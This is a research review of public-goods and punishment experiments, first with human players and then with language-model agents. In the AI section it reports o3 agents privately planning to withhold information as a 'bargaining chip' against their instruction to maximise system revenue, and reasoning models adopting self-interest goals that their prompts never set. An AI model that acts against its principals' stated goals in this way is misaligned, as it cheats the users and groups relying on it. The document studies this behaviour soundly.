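As before, α measures how much a player minds earning less than others, and β how much the player minds earning more. If every enforcer meets both conditions, there is an equilibrium in which all n players contribute the same amount, which can be everything they have. If a selfish player gave less, the enforcers would punish that player enough to bring his or her earnings down to no more than their own.

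The second condition ensures that an enforcer would not prefer to punish slightly less. Taking 1 token less from the free rider saves the enforcer c tokens and leaves the enforcer c tokens less far behind each contributor who does not punish. But it also leaves the enforcer further behind the free rider and ahead of the enforcers who punished in full. The enforcer carries out the threat only if these two drawbacks outweigh the two benefits. Writing this as an inequality and solving for c, as Fehr and Schmidt do in their appendix, gives the condition above.

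Take the earlier group, in which the free rider earns 44 tokens and the three contributors earn 24 each. Suppose c is 0.2 and one contributor is an enforcer. The enforcer spends 5 tokens to take 25 from the free rider, and both end up with 19. The free rider would have earned 32 by contributing, so the threat of this punishment gives the free rider enough reason to contribute if they believe it.

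Whether the threat to punish is believable depends on α. An enforcer with α = 1 who does nothing has a satisfaction of 24 − 20/3 = 17.3. Punishing would eliminate the free rider's lead but put the enforcer 5 tokens behind each of the other two contributors, for a satisfaction of 19 − 10/3 = 15.7, so this player would not punish. With α = 4, satisfaction is −2.7 after doing nothing and 5.7 after punishing, so the player would punish. The two choices are equally good at α = 1.5.

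The next table shows how large α must be for each enforcer in a group of four, with an MPCR of 0.4 and β = 0.6. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least β.

| Number of enforcers | c = 0.2 (1 token removes 5) | c = 0.5 (1 token removes 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 1.5 | No α is high enough |
| 2 | Above 0.8 | No α is high enough |
| 3 | Any α | Above 1.8 |
| 4 | Any α | Above 0.6 |

At the lower cost of punishment, one person who strongly dislikes earning less than others can make three selfish players contribute fully, and two people who moderately dislike it can do the same with the other two. At the higher cost, at least three of the four players must be willing to punish. Without punishment, a single selfish player in this group would have been enough to end all contributions.

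A player with a high α is the first to stop contributing in the basic game, but has the most believable threat to punish free riders when punishment is possible.

Fehr and Schmidt use the distribution of preferences described earlier to estimate how often random groups of four would contain enough enforcers. At c = 0.2, roughly the cost of most punishment in Zurich, 61 percent of groups would have enough. At c = 0.5, the same method gives less than 3 percent.

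These percentages depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. At an MPCR of 0.4, an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6, which is the highest value in the assumed population. If the MPCR were slightly lower, nobody would qualify. The calculation also treats everyone with a lower β as purely selfish, although half of them mildly dislike inequality.

The theory also fits the experiments unevenly. Fehr and Schmidt consider 61 percent roughly consistent with the Zurich result, in which about 80 percent of participants contributed everything, but that result comes from the fixed groups. Few members of the changing groups gave everything, although those groups were closer to the one-time game that the theory describes. The theory allows for this, because contributing nothing remains an equilibrium. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will naturally settle on full contribution because it treats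 everyone equally and earns the group the most, but only the fixed groups mostly did so.

### Larger groups and costlier punishment

The second condition implies that, however much the enforcers dislike being behind, the number of players who are not enforcers must be less than 1/c, the amount that 1 token spent on punishment removes from the punished player. If 1 token removes 5, there can be at most four such players. This doesn't restrict a group of four, but a group of 101 would need at least 97 enforcers.

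Punishment is harder to sustain in large groups because a punisher earns less than everyone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others. Economists call this a second-order free-rider problem, because these contributors benefit from the punishment without paying for it. Fehr and Schmidt expected moderate changes in group size to make little difference, since a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very high α. But a very large group would need far more than one such person.

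This limit applies to the equilibrium in Proposition 5, where enforcers compare themselves with everyone in the group. In that equilibrium, a few enforcers are enough only if the group is small and punishing costs little. A large population might still sustain punishment if people compared themselves only with a few neighbours, or if a group shared the cost of punishing.

*A comparative statics analysis of punishment in public-good experiments* (Nikiforakis and Normann, 2008) varied how much money a punishment point took from its target while keeping the price to the punisher the same. Contributions rose as punishment became more effective. When punishment was too weak, contributions still declined, and groups earned less than they would have without it. This agrees with the direction of the table above, although people may punish for reasons other than unequal earnings. In their 1999 version,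 Fehr and Gächter found that free riding made cooperators angry, and angrier the further a free rider fell below the group's standard.

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

Punishment reduces the earnings of both the punisher and the person punished. When the three contributors in the earlier example each assign one point, the free rider loses 13.2 tokens and the contributors spend 3 in total, which lowers the group's earnings from 116 tokens to 99.8.

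Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how much more the free rider contributes afterwards. If the free rider gives all 20 tokens from then on, the group's total rises by 12 tokens per round, and the group makes up the loss in the second round. If the free rider gives only 4.6 tokens more, the average response in the fixed groups, the total rises by less than 3 tokens per round. The group then needs about six rounds to recover, even if nobody punishes again.

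Fehr and Gächter found a similar pattern over time. At first, the fixed groups earned less with punishment than without it, but they earned more from the fourth round onward. The changing groups earned more only in the last two rounds. By the last round, the gain was about 20 percent in fixed groups and 10 percent in changing groups.

Those gains are much smaller than the rise in contributions alone would have produced. Before the losses from punishment are subtracted, a group's average earnings are 20 tokens plus 0.6 times its average contribution. The higher contributions in the last round alone would have raised earnings by about 41 percent in fixed groups and 30 percent in changing ones. Punishment cancelled half of that potential gain in fixed groups and two thirds in changing ones.

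Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) compared a short game with a much longer one in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment*. In the longer game, punishment raised earnings as well as contributions. Once a group had established high contributions, its members rarely needed to punish, so the early losses were small compared with the group's later gains.

An experiment that ends after a few rounds can make punishment look more wasteful than it would be in a lasting group, where later cooperation can make up for its cost. People who keep meeting new partners may never recover that cost, because each new partner may be another free rider who has not yet learned that others will punish.

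### Retaliation

In Zurich, players could not retaliate against whoever punished them, because they never learned who it was. Outside the laboratory, people often know. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could see who had punished them and punish them back. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all.

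Retaliation makes punishment more expensive. In the Zurich game, a contributor who earns 24 tokens can spend 1 token to take 4.4 from a free rider who earns 44. If the free rider then spends 1 token to retaliate, the contributor loses another 2.4. In total, the contributor loses 3.4 tokens and the free rider loses 5.4, so each token the contributor loses costs the free rider about 1.6 tokens, compared with 4.4 without retaliation.

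Under Proposition 5, if enforcers expected this retaliation every time, a group of four could include only one player who was not an enforcer, instead of three. Free riders who retaliate can therefore undermine cooperation even if their number stays the same, because they raise the number of enforcers a group needs.

### Punishing those who contribute

Antisocial punishment is punishment aimed at players who contributed as much as the punisher or more. There was some punishment of high contributors in Zurich too, although it was rare and did not increase with the size of the contribution. Fehr and Gächter used a questionnaire to find out why. They list five possible reasons:

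- Some points were probably mistakes.
- People who gave nearly everything sometimes thought that even an above-average contribution was too low.
- Some players wanted to earn more than the others.
- Some free riders expected cooperators to punish them and took revenge in advance.
- Others wanted revenge for an earlier round and assumed that the cooperators were responsible.

Antisocial punishment wastes money and also removes the incentive to contribute that punishment is supposed to create. Suppose every player receives three punishment points in every round, regardless of what they contribute, and so loses 30 percent of their earnings. If the other three players contribute everything, a contributor keeps 70 percent of 32 tokens, or 22.4, and a free rider keeps 70 percent of 44, or 30.8. Free riding is still the better choice, even though punishment is frequent and expensive. Punishment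 deters free riding only if free riders lose considerably more from it than contributors do.

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment in 16 cities. Participants in every city punished free riders, but the amount of antisocial punishment varied greatly. In some cities, participants punished high contributors almost as much as low ones, and the opportunity to punish did little to raise contributions. Antisocial punishment was more common in societies with weaker norms of civic cooperation and a weaker rule of law.

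The students in Zurich are therefore a favourable case. They agreed on who deserved punishment, and the punishment stage does not itself produce that agreement. Proposition 5 does not cover the punishment of contributors, because its selfish players never spend money on punishment. A population with few free riders could still fail to sustain cooperation if enough people punished those who contributed.

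### Choosing a group with sanctions

In the experiments described so far, participants could not choose whether to play with punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), they chose repeatedly between a group with sanctions and one without. Most people avoided the group with sanctions at first, but over time nearly everyone moved there and contributed almost everything, while cooperation in the other group collapsed.

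With the Zurich payoffs, even a selfish player would gain by moving to a group where everyone contributes everything and doing the same, provided its members would punish free riding. Members of such a group earn close to 32 tokens per round if they rarely need to punish, compared with 20 in a group where nobody contributes.

Within a single group, people who copy the highest earner will copy free riding unless someone punishes it. When people compare groups instead, they may copy a whole set of rules under which contributors do better. The early members matter because they must pay for punishment before the group has any advantage that would attract others.

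### When punishment raises total earnings

Most experiments change one condition at a time, so they cannot show which conditions matter most or how they combine. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once. Groups had 2 to 20 players and played for up to 30 rounds, with an MPCR between 0.06 and 0.7. Some players could chat, see one another's earnings or pay to reward one another. The researchers ran each version with and without punishment, using 7,100 participants recruited online.

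They first ran 160 such pairs of games once each to look for patterns. They then tested those patterns on 20 new pairs, running each pair 8 to 12 times. To compare earnings across games, they used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything.

| Set of games | Contributions without punishment | Contributions with punishment | Earnings without punishment | Earnings with punishment |
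|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Second | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Punishment raised contributions but lowered earnings on average, though the fall in earnings in the second set narrowly missed statistical significance. On this scale, a rise of 7 percentage points in contributions should by itself add about 0.07 to earnings, but earnings in the first set fell by 0.08. Punishment must therefore have used up about 0.15, roughly twice what the extra contributions added. This estimate is approximate because some of the games also included rewards.

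Without punishment, these participants contributed far more than those in Zurich, where fixed groups gave 38 percent of their tokens and changing groups gave 19 percent. Punishment therefore had less room to raise contributions. It will tend to be most useful where cooperation would otherwise fail, and not worth its cost where most people already contribute.

Results varied widely around the average. In the second set, punishment lowered earnings by 44 percent in the worst case (from 0.72 to 0.40) and raised them by 29 percent in the best (from 0.63 to 0.81). The largest improvement in the first set was 43 percent, but that figure is less reliable because estimating it required combining similar games.

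Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models to predict a group's earnings with punishment, using the features of the game and the group's earnings without punishment. To see how much the best model relied on a feature, they shuffled that feature's values among the games and measured how much worse the predictions became.

Communication mattered most. Shuffling its values increased the prediction error by 60 percent, more than three times the increase from shuffling any other feature, and punishment consistently worked better when players could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players may use the chat to agree on what everyone should contribute and when to punish, which could prevent retaliation and excessive punishment, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

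The effects of other features depended on how they were combined. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only if players could communicate, and less so if they could see one another's earnings. Punishment has been found to be more beneficial in the long run, but time alone may not help a group whose members cannot agree on what to expect from one another. Starting the tokens in the pot, so that players had to withdraw what they wanted to keep, improved the results of punishment if players could withdraw any amount but worsened them if players had to take everything or nothing.

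More surprisingly, the amount of harm that a token of punishment caused was almost useless for prediction. This seems to contradict Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment and Proposition 5. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the strength of punishment, or that their model may have fitted accidental patterns in the first set of games.

The range of ratios they tested may be another reason. One token spent on punishment removed at most 4 tokens, and many groups had more than ten players. Nearly everyone in such a group would have to be an enforcer even at the most favourable ratio, according to the limit derived from Proposition 5, so raising the ratio from 1 to 4 might make little difference. Nikiforakis and Normann varied the ratio in small groups, where it should matter much more according to the theory.

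People were poor at predicting whether punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict the results of the 20 new pairs of games. The average forecast in each group was hardly better than assuming that every game would produce the average result, and none of the 553 forecasters did better than the best statistical model, which explained about half of the variation. The model's predictions are for people recruited from two online platforms. They could be less accurate elsewhere, because Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that results differed between cities.

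## Experiments with self-serving members in groups of AI agents

The argument in the first section assumes that AI agents, or the users who instruct them, cooperate only if enough others do. Several researchers have tested language models in the games used with human participants, and some have put one or two uncooperative members in the group. Some models cut their contributions after meeting defectors, others keep cooperating at a loss, and many give nothing from the start. These groups have at most ten members, so they cannot show what share of defectors would make cooperation collapse in a large population. Experiments with up to 256 agents are discussed later, along with models of how users choose and copy agents.

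### Giving in a single round

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had ten language models play a four-player public goods game. Each player starts with 100 points and gives all or none of them. The pot doubles before the four players split it equally, so the MPCR is 0.5. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone gives and 100 if nobody does. If only one player keeps their points, that player ends up with 250 and the other three get 150 each.

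The models came in pairs, each with one model that answers directly and one reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Answers directly | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
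| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |
| Qwen3-30B | 64% | The same, with extended thinking | 0% |

The reasoning model gave less in every pair, but the drop was small for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely gave even without reasoning.

The two models in a pair may differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason. When they asked it to write out five or six steps before choosing, its contributions fell by about 60 percent. With 15 steps, it contributed in only 33 percent of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by 58 percent.

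An agent that understands the game and aims only to maximise its own points will give nothing in the first round, and three of the five reasoning models came very close to that. However, the prompt did not tell the models to do this. It gave the rules and described everything else, such as good strategies and future interaction, as uncertain. In one five-step example, GPT-4o's last step was to account for the uncertainty and maximise self-interest, an aim that was not in the prompt. A user could therefore end up with a self-serving agent without asking for one.

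Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have picked up this habit from training and tests in which success means doing better than others, but they did not test this explanation. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, though recent models also tend to defect in one-shot games, as the next section describes.

### Rising schedules without a decline

A single choice does not show whether an agent would respond to what others do, so Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, asked language models for something close to a contribution schedule. The study is a working draft by one researcher. It covers only Qwen 2.5, a 2024 model family, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training).

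The agents played the same game as the students in Zurich. Teo asked how much an agent would give if each of the others gave 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20 tokens, and repeated each question twenty times. For every extra token from each of the others, the largest model would give another 0.47 to 0.70 tokens, depending on how much randomness Teo allowed in its answers. A model with 7 billion parameters would give another 0.25 to 0.34, and one with 1.5 billion another 0.12 to 0.23. The Zurich students' average contribution rose by 0.425, so the largest model counts as an imperfect conditional cooperator, at least in its answers to hypothetical questions.

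But the agents' contributions rose slightly when they played ten rounds in groups of four copies, by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round depending on model size. Contributions by students in St. Gallen, whose results Teo used for comparison, fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The agents' contributions fell under only a few combinations of settings, all of which involved a model with 3 billion parameters and instructions that presented the game as a competition.

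Teo concludes that the agents are "static" players, meaning that a model takes its level of strategic reasoning from the general kind of game it recognises and keeps that level throughout, without revising its expectations. A level-0 player does not think about the other players, a level-1 player plays the best response to level-0 players, and so on. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But it generally did not cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt identified that round as the last.

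The last-round result is good evidence that these agents did not reason backward from the end. The lack of a decline is weaker evidence that they ignored one another, because agents could react to one another in every round while their contributions rose. Whether contributions rise or fall depends on the whole schedule, not only on how steeply it rises. The average Zurich schedule starts at about 1 token when the others give nothing, and a group that follows it falls to 1.7 tokens. If the schedule started at 6 tokens and rose just as steeply, a group that began at 8 tokens would go to 9.4, 10.0 and 10.2, and settle near 10.4.

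These groups also contained no free rider, so the ten rounds do not show how the agents would respond to one. They do show that cooperation in a population of identical agents need not decline by itself, whereas it would in a group of the imperfect matchers from Zurich.

Copies of one model also differ much less than people do. Teo found that no single combination of settings reproduced the spread of human contributions. If the copies all required the same level of cooperation from others, they might tolerate many free riders and then all stop cooperating at once, like the uniform population in the threshold model.

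Larger or newer models may behave differently. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso, covering 25 models and 38 games, in which models do defect in the last round of a game with a known end. Teo suggests that backward reasoning may begin in models larger than those in the draft.

An appendix adds a stage in which players can spend 1 token to remove 3 from another player. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, punishment lowered contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size. At three of the six sizes, players who had given more received more punishment, which resembles antisocial punishment. Agents running the largest model punished low contributors instead, but their contributions did not rise either.

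Revenge does not explain the punishment of high contributors, because agents that had been punished in one round were about as likely to punish in the next as agents that had not. Small models may simply give larger numbers to larger contributions when asked to put a number beside each player. Teo treats the pattern as tentative. It changed with the size of the model and the wording of the prompt, and the software counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish. The next section discusses whether more capable agents can use sanctions well.

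### Mixed groups and the 81 percent figure

Testing whether uncooperative agents change how others behave requires putting both kinds in the same group. An early test used GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake full of fish, that collapses if they take too much. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit to a group that had learned to fish sustainably. This made groups more likely to exhaust the lake. Curvo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main GovSim experiments and confirmed that large models preserved the resource better than small ones. In mixed groups, they also found the opposite influence, with stronger models leading weaker ones towards restraint. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old.

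Li and Shirado varied the mixture more systematically, forming groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 with every number of o1 agents from zero to four. They ran each mixture 100 times, and each group played ten rounds of the game described above. The agents saw how many of the others had contributed in the previous round and what they themselves had earned, but did not know how many rounds there would be.

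Groups of four GPT-4o agents kept contributing at a very high rate, and groups of four o1 agents stayed at around 20 percent. In mixed groups, GPT-4o contributed less as the game went on, and the decline was steeper when there were more o1 agents. Since GPT-4o's contributions did not decline in groups of its own, it seems to have been responding to o1 and not simply to the length of the game. In studies of human players, this behavior is called conditional cooperation. The o1 agents also adapted, contributing somewhat more when they played with GPT-4o.

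In the groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent, according to an earlier version of the paper by Li and Shirado. The group average therefore started at 57.5 percent, and it later settled below 50 percent. If each agent's chance of contributing had equalled the share of the other three who had just contributed, the average would have stayed at 57.5 percent. The decline suggests that the agents matched each other's contributions imperfectly. But cooperation unraveled only partially, even though half the group was an uncooperative model.

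The o1 agents gave sometimes and responded to the others, so they were not strict free riders. An agent that never gave might have done more damage, as the free rider did in the first section's example with three exact matchers.

Press coverage made the effect sound much larger. *Smarter AI models show more selfish behavior* (Petrova, 2025) quotes Li as saying that the reasoning models' selfishness became contagious, "dragging down cooperative non-reasoning models by 81% in collective performance." The published paper does not contain that figure, but it does report that groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over the ten rounds and groups of four o1 agents earned 740, which is 81 percent less.

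The 81 percent is the difference between a group made up entirely of one model and a group made up entirely of the other, so it does not measure how selfish agents affect cooperative ones.

The totals also appear to leave out the 100 points that every agent receives in each round, because four agents who kept everything for ten rounds would finish with 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total, so a group that makes 40 choices can gain at most 4,000. Gains of 3,932 and 740 would mean that the agents contributed 98 and 18.5 percent of the time, which fits the rates that Li and Shirado report. With those points included, the totals would be 7,932 and 4,740, and the second would be 40 percent lower than the first.

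In the mixed groups, o1 agents tended to earn more than their GPT-4o partners, at least in the early rounds, but the group earned less in total with each o1 agent added. These groups used only the two OpenAI models, both from 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept giving even with extended thinking, so groups that mixed Claude agents with and without it might have shown hardly any decline.

### A defector who promises to cooperate

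In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used defectors that could not adapt. Their game was a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In their version, four agents each broadcast one word to the others and then choose stag or hare. If all four choose stag, each earns 10 points. An agent that chooses hare always earns 3, and an agent that chooses stag earns nothing if anyone else chooses hare.

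The scripted defectors always broadcast "stag" and then chose hare. The other agents were language models told to maximise their own score, and they could see everything that happened in earlier rounds. The table shows the percentage of the language models that chose stag, from 20 games of five rounds in each version.

| Scripted defectors | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
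| None | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
| One | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One, defecting half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

With one constant defector, cooperation among the others dropped immediately and then settled at about 30 to 40 percent. With two defectors, it fell from 100 to 23 percent by the second round, then recovered slightly. By the last round, the difference between having one defector and having two was well within the margin of error.

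Under the rules of this game, a single defector makes success impossible, so these falls do not show what share of defectors would make cooperation collapse in a public goods game. Once an agent expects the same player to choose hare again, choosing stag earns it nothing and helps nobody. Switching to hare earns it 3 points and takes nothing from the others, so even an agent that cared only about the group would switch. By contrast, in the public goods game from the first section, three contributors playing with one free rider still earn more than they would if nobody gave. El Mir and colleagues warn that the rule requiring all four to cooperate may exaggerate the effect of a defector.

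The version in which the defector cooperates half the time looks more like unraveling. If the other three had always chosen stag, the hunt would have succeeded in about half the rounds and paid them 5 points per round on average, compared with 3 for hare. But the hunt succeeded in only 12 percent of rounds, and the three earned 2.4 points on average. Once some of them switched to hare, the rest had little reason to keep choosing stag.

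The models also differed widely. In the main groups, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched permanently to hare after the first betrayal in every game where they were not the defector. Qwen 2.5 did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama 3.3 in 3 of 13. The level of 30 to 40 percent therefore averages over models that gave up and models that mostly did not, and groups drawn from other models could have settled at a different level. Against a constant defector, the models that gave up earned 2.42 points per round, while the persistent ones earned 0.45.

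This persistence looks more like a misreading of the situation than generosity. After four failed hunts, one Qwen agent wrote that the repeated cooperative words might indicate growing trust and chose stag again. Some human contributions may come from similar confusion.

El Mir and colleagues also ran groups that included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude switched permanently to hare in all 17 of its games in groups of four, but in only 8 of 14 in groups of six. GPT-4o also switched permanently in every game in groups of four, sometimes choosing hare from the first round, before anyone had betrayed it. In groups of five and six, it did so in fewer than half its games. A model's reaction to a defector can therefore vary with group size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only one of the six models released after 2024.

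Cooperation could also collapse without a defector. In one version, each agent could see the words of only two neighbours. The hunt succeeded every time when agents did not know that messages were hidden from them, but in only 5 percent of rounds when the prompt told them. El Mir and colleagues conjecture that the agents began to worry about what the unseen players intended. Part of the collapse may be due to the prompt, which encouraged this worry by asking agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. In a large population of AI delegates, most agents will know that they cannot see most of the others, so suspicion of defection could matter as much as actual defection.

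### Failing to help when helping is free

In all these games, an agent that defects gains or protects something for itself. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes that motive. Ten copies of the same model each hold different pieces of information and always have two paid tasks to complete. Each task requires four pieces, most of which other agents hold. Agents can request and send pieces without limit. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy.

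Yadav and colleagues told every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others. The best policy is to ask for every missing piece, send whatever others request, and submit each task as soon as it is ready. Scripted agents that did this completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The language models completed far fewer, and two other versions of the experiment help explain why. In one, the software sent all the requests, and the agents only had to answer them and submit their tasks. In the other, the software answered all the requests. The table shows completed tasks as a percentage of the scripted agents' total.

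| Model | Agents do everything | Software sends requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 and GPT-5-mini were weak at answering requests, since they did almost perfectly when the software answered for them. Gemini 2.5 Flash helped when others asked but was poor at asking for what it needed. General ability predicted the results poorly. For example, o3 completed only a third as many tasks as the smaller o3-mini.

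Yadav and colleagues also read the private notes that agents wrote before acting. They found talk of withholding information or using it as leverage in 39 percent of o3's notes, and in one note o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". They found no such talk in the notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. The o3 agents could have shared the information for free, and bargaining over it reduced the revenue they were instructed to maximise.

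Bargaining is only part of the explanation. When the agents did everything themselves, o3-mini answered 95 percent of the requests it received, but it completed far fewer tasks when the software sent requests on its behalf. A model that was unwilling to help would have done badly both times. The constant stream of automatic requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini, so a low score in that version does not always mean that a model withheld help.

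Two small changes considerably raised some models' output. A bonus for each piece sent, worth 10 percent of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Spelling out the best policy in the instructions raised o3's output by 83 percent and doubled GPT-5-mini's. The two best models hardly responded to either change.

All eight models date from 2025. Each group used only one model, so the experiment does not show how a helpful agent reacts to an unhelpful one. It still complicates the argument about self-serving agents, because an agent that gets no answer cannot easily tell whether the other agent is serving its own user, bargaining for no good reason, or failing to keep up. If it cooperates only with those who cooperate, it may withdraw in all three cases. Cooperation could then start to break down even in a population where no user had deployed a self-serving agent, and rules against such agents would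 not prevent it.

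## Experiments with sanctions, reputation and contracts among AI agents

Punishment restored cooperation among people in Zurich even though the free riders stayed in their groups. Researchers have tested similar measures on language-model agents. Some are peer sanctions, which an agent can choose to use at its own expense. Others are imposed rules, which a platform or the game's software applies automatically to every agent. An agent can leave peer sanctions to others, aim them at contributors, or retaliate against whoever uses them. Imposed rules avoid these problems only if the platform can observe what each agent does and enforce the rules.

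### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people gradually moved to a group with sanctions. Seven copies of one language model play 15 rounds, each with three steps:

1. Each agent joins either a group with sanctions or a group without them.
2. Each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to its own group's pot. The pot grows by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members split it equally.
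3. Each agent receives another 20 tokens. Members of the group with sanctions can spend these on one another. A token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment takes 3 from the target.

If all seven agents join the same group, the MPCR is 1.6/7, or about 0.23, and an agent gains 15.4 tokens by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. If nobody punishes, each agent earns 52 tokens per round when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

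The prompt gives agents the rules but no goal. Agents can see what everyone did in recent rounds, but they cannot talk, and the software renumbers them every round so they cannot track one another over time.

| Player | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
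| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

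The first four models answer directly, and their contributions rose during the game. One Llama agent gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. Among the reasoning models, contributions by o1-mini fell to zero as its agents abandoned the group with sanctions. At low and medium effort, o3-mini gave about the same amount throughout. Contributions by o1-preview and by o3-mini at high effort fluctuated.

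Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models struggle to cooperate, but in their results o3-mini gave more at higher reasoning effort. The evidence for that increase is weak, because high costs limited o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini to one run each, compared with five for the other models. All nine model versions tested date from 2024 or early 2025.

The differences between models mostly persisted when the game changed. With a multiplier of 2.5 instead of 1.6, Llama still gave nearly everything, while o1-mini's contributions fell to only 1.4 tokens. This fall is surprising because people usually contribute more when the MPCR is higher, but it also comes from one run.

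### Rewards more often than punishment

All nine versions gave more rewards than punishments, whereas people in the original experiment did the opposite. Most of the models still paid to punish, and it cost them a lot.

We can estimate from the table how much punishment reduced earnings. Rewards only move tokens from one agent to another, so without punishment the average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. For GPT-4o, which hardly punished, this gives 48.2 tokens, almost exactly what its agents earned. For high-effort o3-mini it gives 47.5 tokens, but its agents earned 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if none of them had contributed or punished.

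The threat of punishment was probably not why Llama agents contributed. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues made each punishment token deduct 1 token instead of 3, Llama's average contribution was 18.8, practically unchanged. When they tripled the number of tokens needed to punish, it was 18.5. Agents could also join the group with sanctions in every version of the experiment, so the results cannot show how much Llama would have contributed without that group.

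Rewards could in principle have replaced punishment. If all seven agents contribute everything and each divides its second 20 tokens equally among the other six, each receives 20 tokens in rewards. An agent that kept its first 20 tokens would gain only 15.4, and it would lose 20 if the others stopped rewarding it. This works only if rewards depend on contributions. One Llama agent proposed to "reward all agents equally" after everyone had contributed fully. If a group continued this policy after somebody stopped contributing, free riders would have no reason to change.

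A threat of punishment takes fewer tokens to maintain, because players spend nothing on it while everyone cooperates. If one player did free ride, one punishment token from each of the other six would take 18 tokens from that player, enough to cancel the gain.

The experiment's published averages do not separate punishments of low contributors from punishments of high ones, so it is less clear whom the agents punished. In Teo's experiment with Qwen models, both kinds of punishment occurred, depending on the model's size.

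Punishment can backfire when its target can leave, as it did with one o1-mini agent. The agent joined the group with sanctions in the first round, gave 10 tokens, and finished the round with a net loss of about 11 tokens because others had punished it. It then moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing, explaining that it could free ride there without penalties. Players in Zurich could not leave, and they usually gave more after being punished.

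The agents had new numbers every round, so they could not take revenge on a particular punisher, but they still seem to have considered possible retaliation. Among the models whose contributions rose, about 31 percent of the explanations for rewards and punishments mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. GPT-4o sorted these explanations into categories, and an agent's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Still, avoiding retaliation might be one reason these models preferred rewards.

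### Recent models without any mechanism

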